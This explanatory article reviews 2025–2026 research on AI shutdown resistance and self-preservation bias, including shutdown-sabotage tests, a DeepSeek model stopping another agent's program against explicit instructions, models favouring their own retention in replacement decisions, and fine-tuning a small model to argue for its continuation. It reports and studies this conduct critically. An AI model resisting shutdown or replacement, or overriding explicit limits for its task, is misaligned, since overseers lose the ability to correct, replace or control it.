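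Habryka doesn't accept that protecting one task is different from trying to stay on in general. Staying on is a convergent goal because it helps with so many separate tasks, so a model that protects one task is already following the general pattern. To follow it more widely, the model would only have to notice that the same reasoning applies to other tasks. It also wouldn't need a goal that lasted from one conversation to the next. In Habryka's example, an AI gets a new goal in every session. If it worked out each time that staying on would help, it would resist shutdown as consistently as a system with one permanent goal.

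Nanda and Habryka disagree most about what designers can control. Nanda says that if people can set a model's goals in each session, they can also set limits in plain language and tell the model that the limits come first. He regards a model that adopts the goals it is given as a powerful and dangerous tool, and a model whose own goals persist across sessions as a dangerous agent. Habryka expects instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and says it may already be impossible to make a model give it up in general.

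Habryka is right about the structure of the reasoning, since the inequality for guarding a switch depends on the values of being on and being off, whether they come from a prompt or from training. But as Nanda says, the source matters to anyone trying to change those values. The experiment supports him for three models and one well-worded instruction that dealt specifically with shutdown. Another commenter guesses that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have worked as well. Nanda agrees, because the user's intent would be unclear to the model in such an odd situation. His remedy therefore depends on people foreseeing the conflicts a model will encounter, which is the difficulty Habryka began with.

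### How far the results extend

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he argues that the experiments are weak evidence about situations where an AI is about to cause a catastrophe. Palisade's test was a single study of a single task and involved no significant harm. Clearer instructions also weakened the effect, and most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models tested, xAI's Grok 4. When models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance was 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was instructed that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

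These are reasonable grounds for caution, but two of them also apply to the Google DeepMind experiment, which used much the same task and tested only three models. Those models did not include Grok 4, which resisted most, so the perfect scores don't show that the same wording would work on it.

A newer test on a different model showed a similar pattern. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 a series of maths problems and warned it that the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model resisted in 39% of runs when it received only the warning, and in 2.56% when it had a clear instruction to allow the shutdown, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

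Fangcun AI also found that during a long task, the DeepSeek model stopped a program another AI agent was running to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. Nothing threatened the model's own operation in this case. It put its task ahead of an explicit limit, as it did in some of the shutdown runs, so at least part of its shutdown resistance may come from a general tendency to put the task first.

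One way to check this would be to compare a model's response to its own shutdown with its response when another process it needs is about to stop. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) includes both cases in a set of multiple-choice scenarios for a very small model. Davaripour adjusted the model's internal activity to make it choose *stop* instead of *keep running*. The adjustment changed only four answers, all in scenarios about the model's own shutdown. Four answers are too few to show that the model treats its own shutdown differently, and the model had no real process to protect.

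Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, review 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including self-preservation. Three members of the team separately rated whether each study measures what it claims to measure, covers the whole property, and applies outside the laboratory, then settled each rating by majority vote.

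Uuk and colleagues judge self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They base this on two studies, each rated middling on all three questions. One put 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. Some models justified the act by the good of the organization, so they may have been trying to solve the problem they were given. The other study, mainly of one family of models, found behaviour aimed at preserving the model's existing preferences, but much less of it when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to those preferences. Uuk and colleagues say that role-play and instruction-following could still explain both results.

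The judgement falls to "speculative" under stricter scoring and stays the same under more generous scoring. The review covers models released up to mid-2025 and does not assess the Palisade or Google DeepMind tests.

### Decisions about replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ask each model to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another. They avoid asking models about survival, because training may have taught them to deny caring about it. Each model sees the same test scores twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The replacement's average score is always higher, by up to five percentage points.

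A consistent model gives the same recommendation in both roles. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and switching when it plays the new one. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, but it would also recommend the other system in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models hardly ever did this, so chance doesn't explain the high rates.

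Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning had the highest, at 77.7%. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was only slightly better. In those cases, models playing the old system cited costs and risks of switching that were not in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

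It's less clear that this is self-preservation. The proposed replacement isn't running yet, so a model in that role has no operation of its own to preserve. It may just be arguing for the side it was given. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same scenarios as a neutral outsider, and report that the outsider's verdict was usually closer to the replacement's. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the system in use. But when the difference in scores was small, gpt-oss-20b, the model in their example, mostly favoured keeping the old system even as the outsider. The outsider also has no side to argue for, so comparing it with the other two roles can't separate self-preservation from advocacy.

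Adding to the instructions changed the rates. The researchers tested several additions on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also be asked | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
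| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The third row suggests that the models objected less to a successor that continued the old system, and the fourth suggests that the reasoning version behaved better when it knew about the test. However, the reasoning version's rate with no additions had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so either drop could be partly chance. The last row is firmer evidence that a direct instruction greatly reduced the bias in both versions, as it reduced resistance in the shutdown tests. Even with the instruction, the standard version favoured its own role in almost a third of scenarios.

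A model that rarely resists replacement may still be judging poorly. When the researchers used real test results and the models' real names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. In all these tests, the models only gave a recommendation, and no system was about to be switched off.

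### Training a model to argue for its continuation

Every goal in the Google DeepMind experiment came from the prompt, and one commenter under the post wanted to see shutdown conflict with a drive that came from training. In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy partly addressed this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, using *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses.

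The researchers compared three sets of examples. In the first, a larger model wrote responses in favour of continuing. In the second, it rewrote them in the first person to emphasize the model's own stake in continuing. For instance, when asked whether it is alive, the model says it isn't biologically alive, then explains why its continued operation matters. The third set kept the recommendation to continue but removed the personal stake, leaving practical reasons such as unfinished work.

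The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another AI model played the user for up to eight turns, and a third scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. Training on the examples with first-person reasons produced the highest average score. In one conversation, the model was a university help-desk assistant while the university changed computer systems. The user asked several times for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university leave the assistant running. The conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for this but didn't refuse or deceive.

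The result shows that training can make a small model argue for its own continuation in situations it hasn't seen before. It doesn't show that the personal reasons alone made the difference, because the third set still argued for continuing and gave reasons. A simpler experiment in the same study is another reason for caution. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a related model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, and tested whether it would do the same with other questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each example began with a sentence stating the rule. But when they replaced that sentence with one unrelated to boxes, the rate was still 62.5%, which they can't explain.

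The study doesn't fully answer the commenter either. A test of the instrumental argument would involve training a model to pursue some other goal and seeing whether it worked out that a shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. In this study, the model learned directly to defend its operation, which is closer to imitating behaviour the researchers chose.

### What the 2026 system cards report

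AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports less "self-initiated risky behavior" than in Sonnet 4.6, but weaker overall alignment than in the company's more capable recent models. Self-initiated risky behavior covers much more than shutdown resistance, so we can't infer from the improvement how Sonnet 5 would respond to a shutdown notice.

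OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. As in the shutdown experiments, a limit can keep the model from finishing its task, but here the limit is on what the model may act on. A model could respect that limit and still resist being switched off. The system card also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the evidence that models can recognize when they are being tested.
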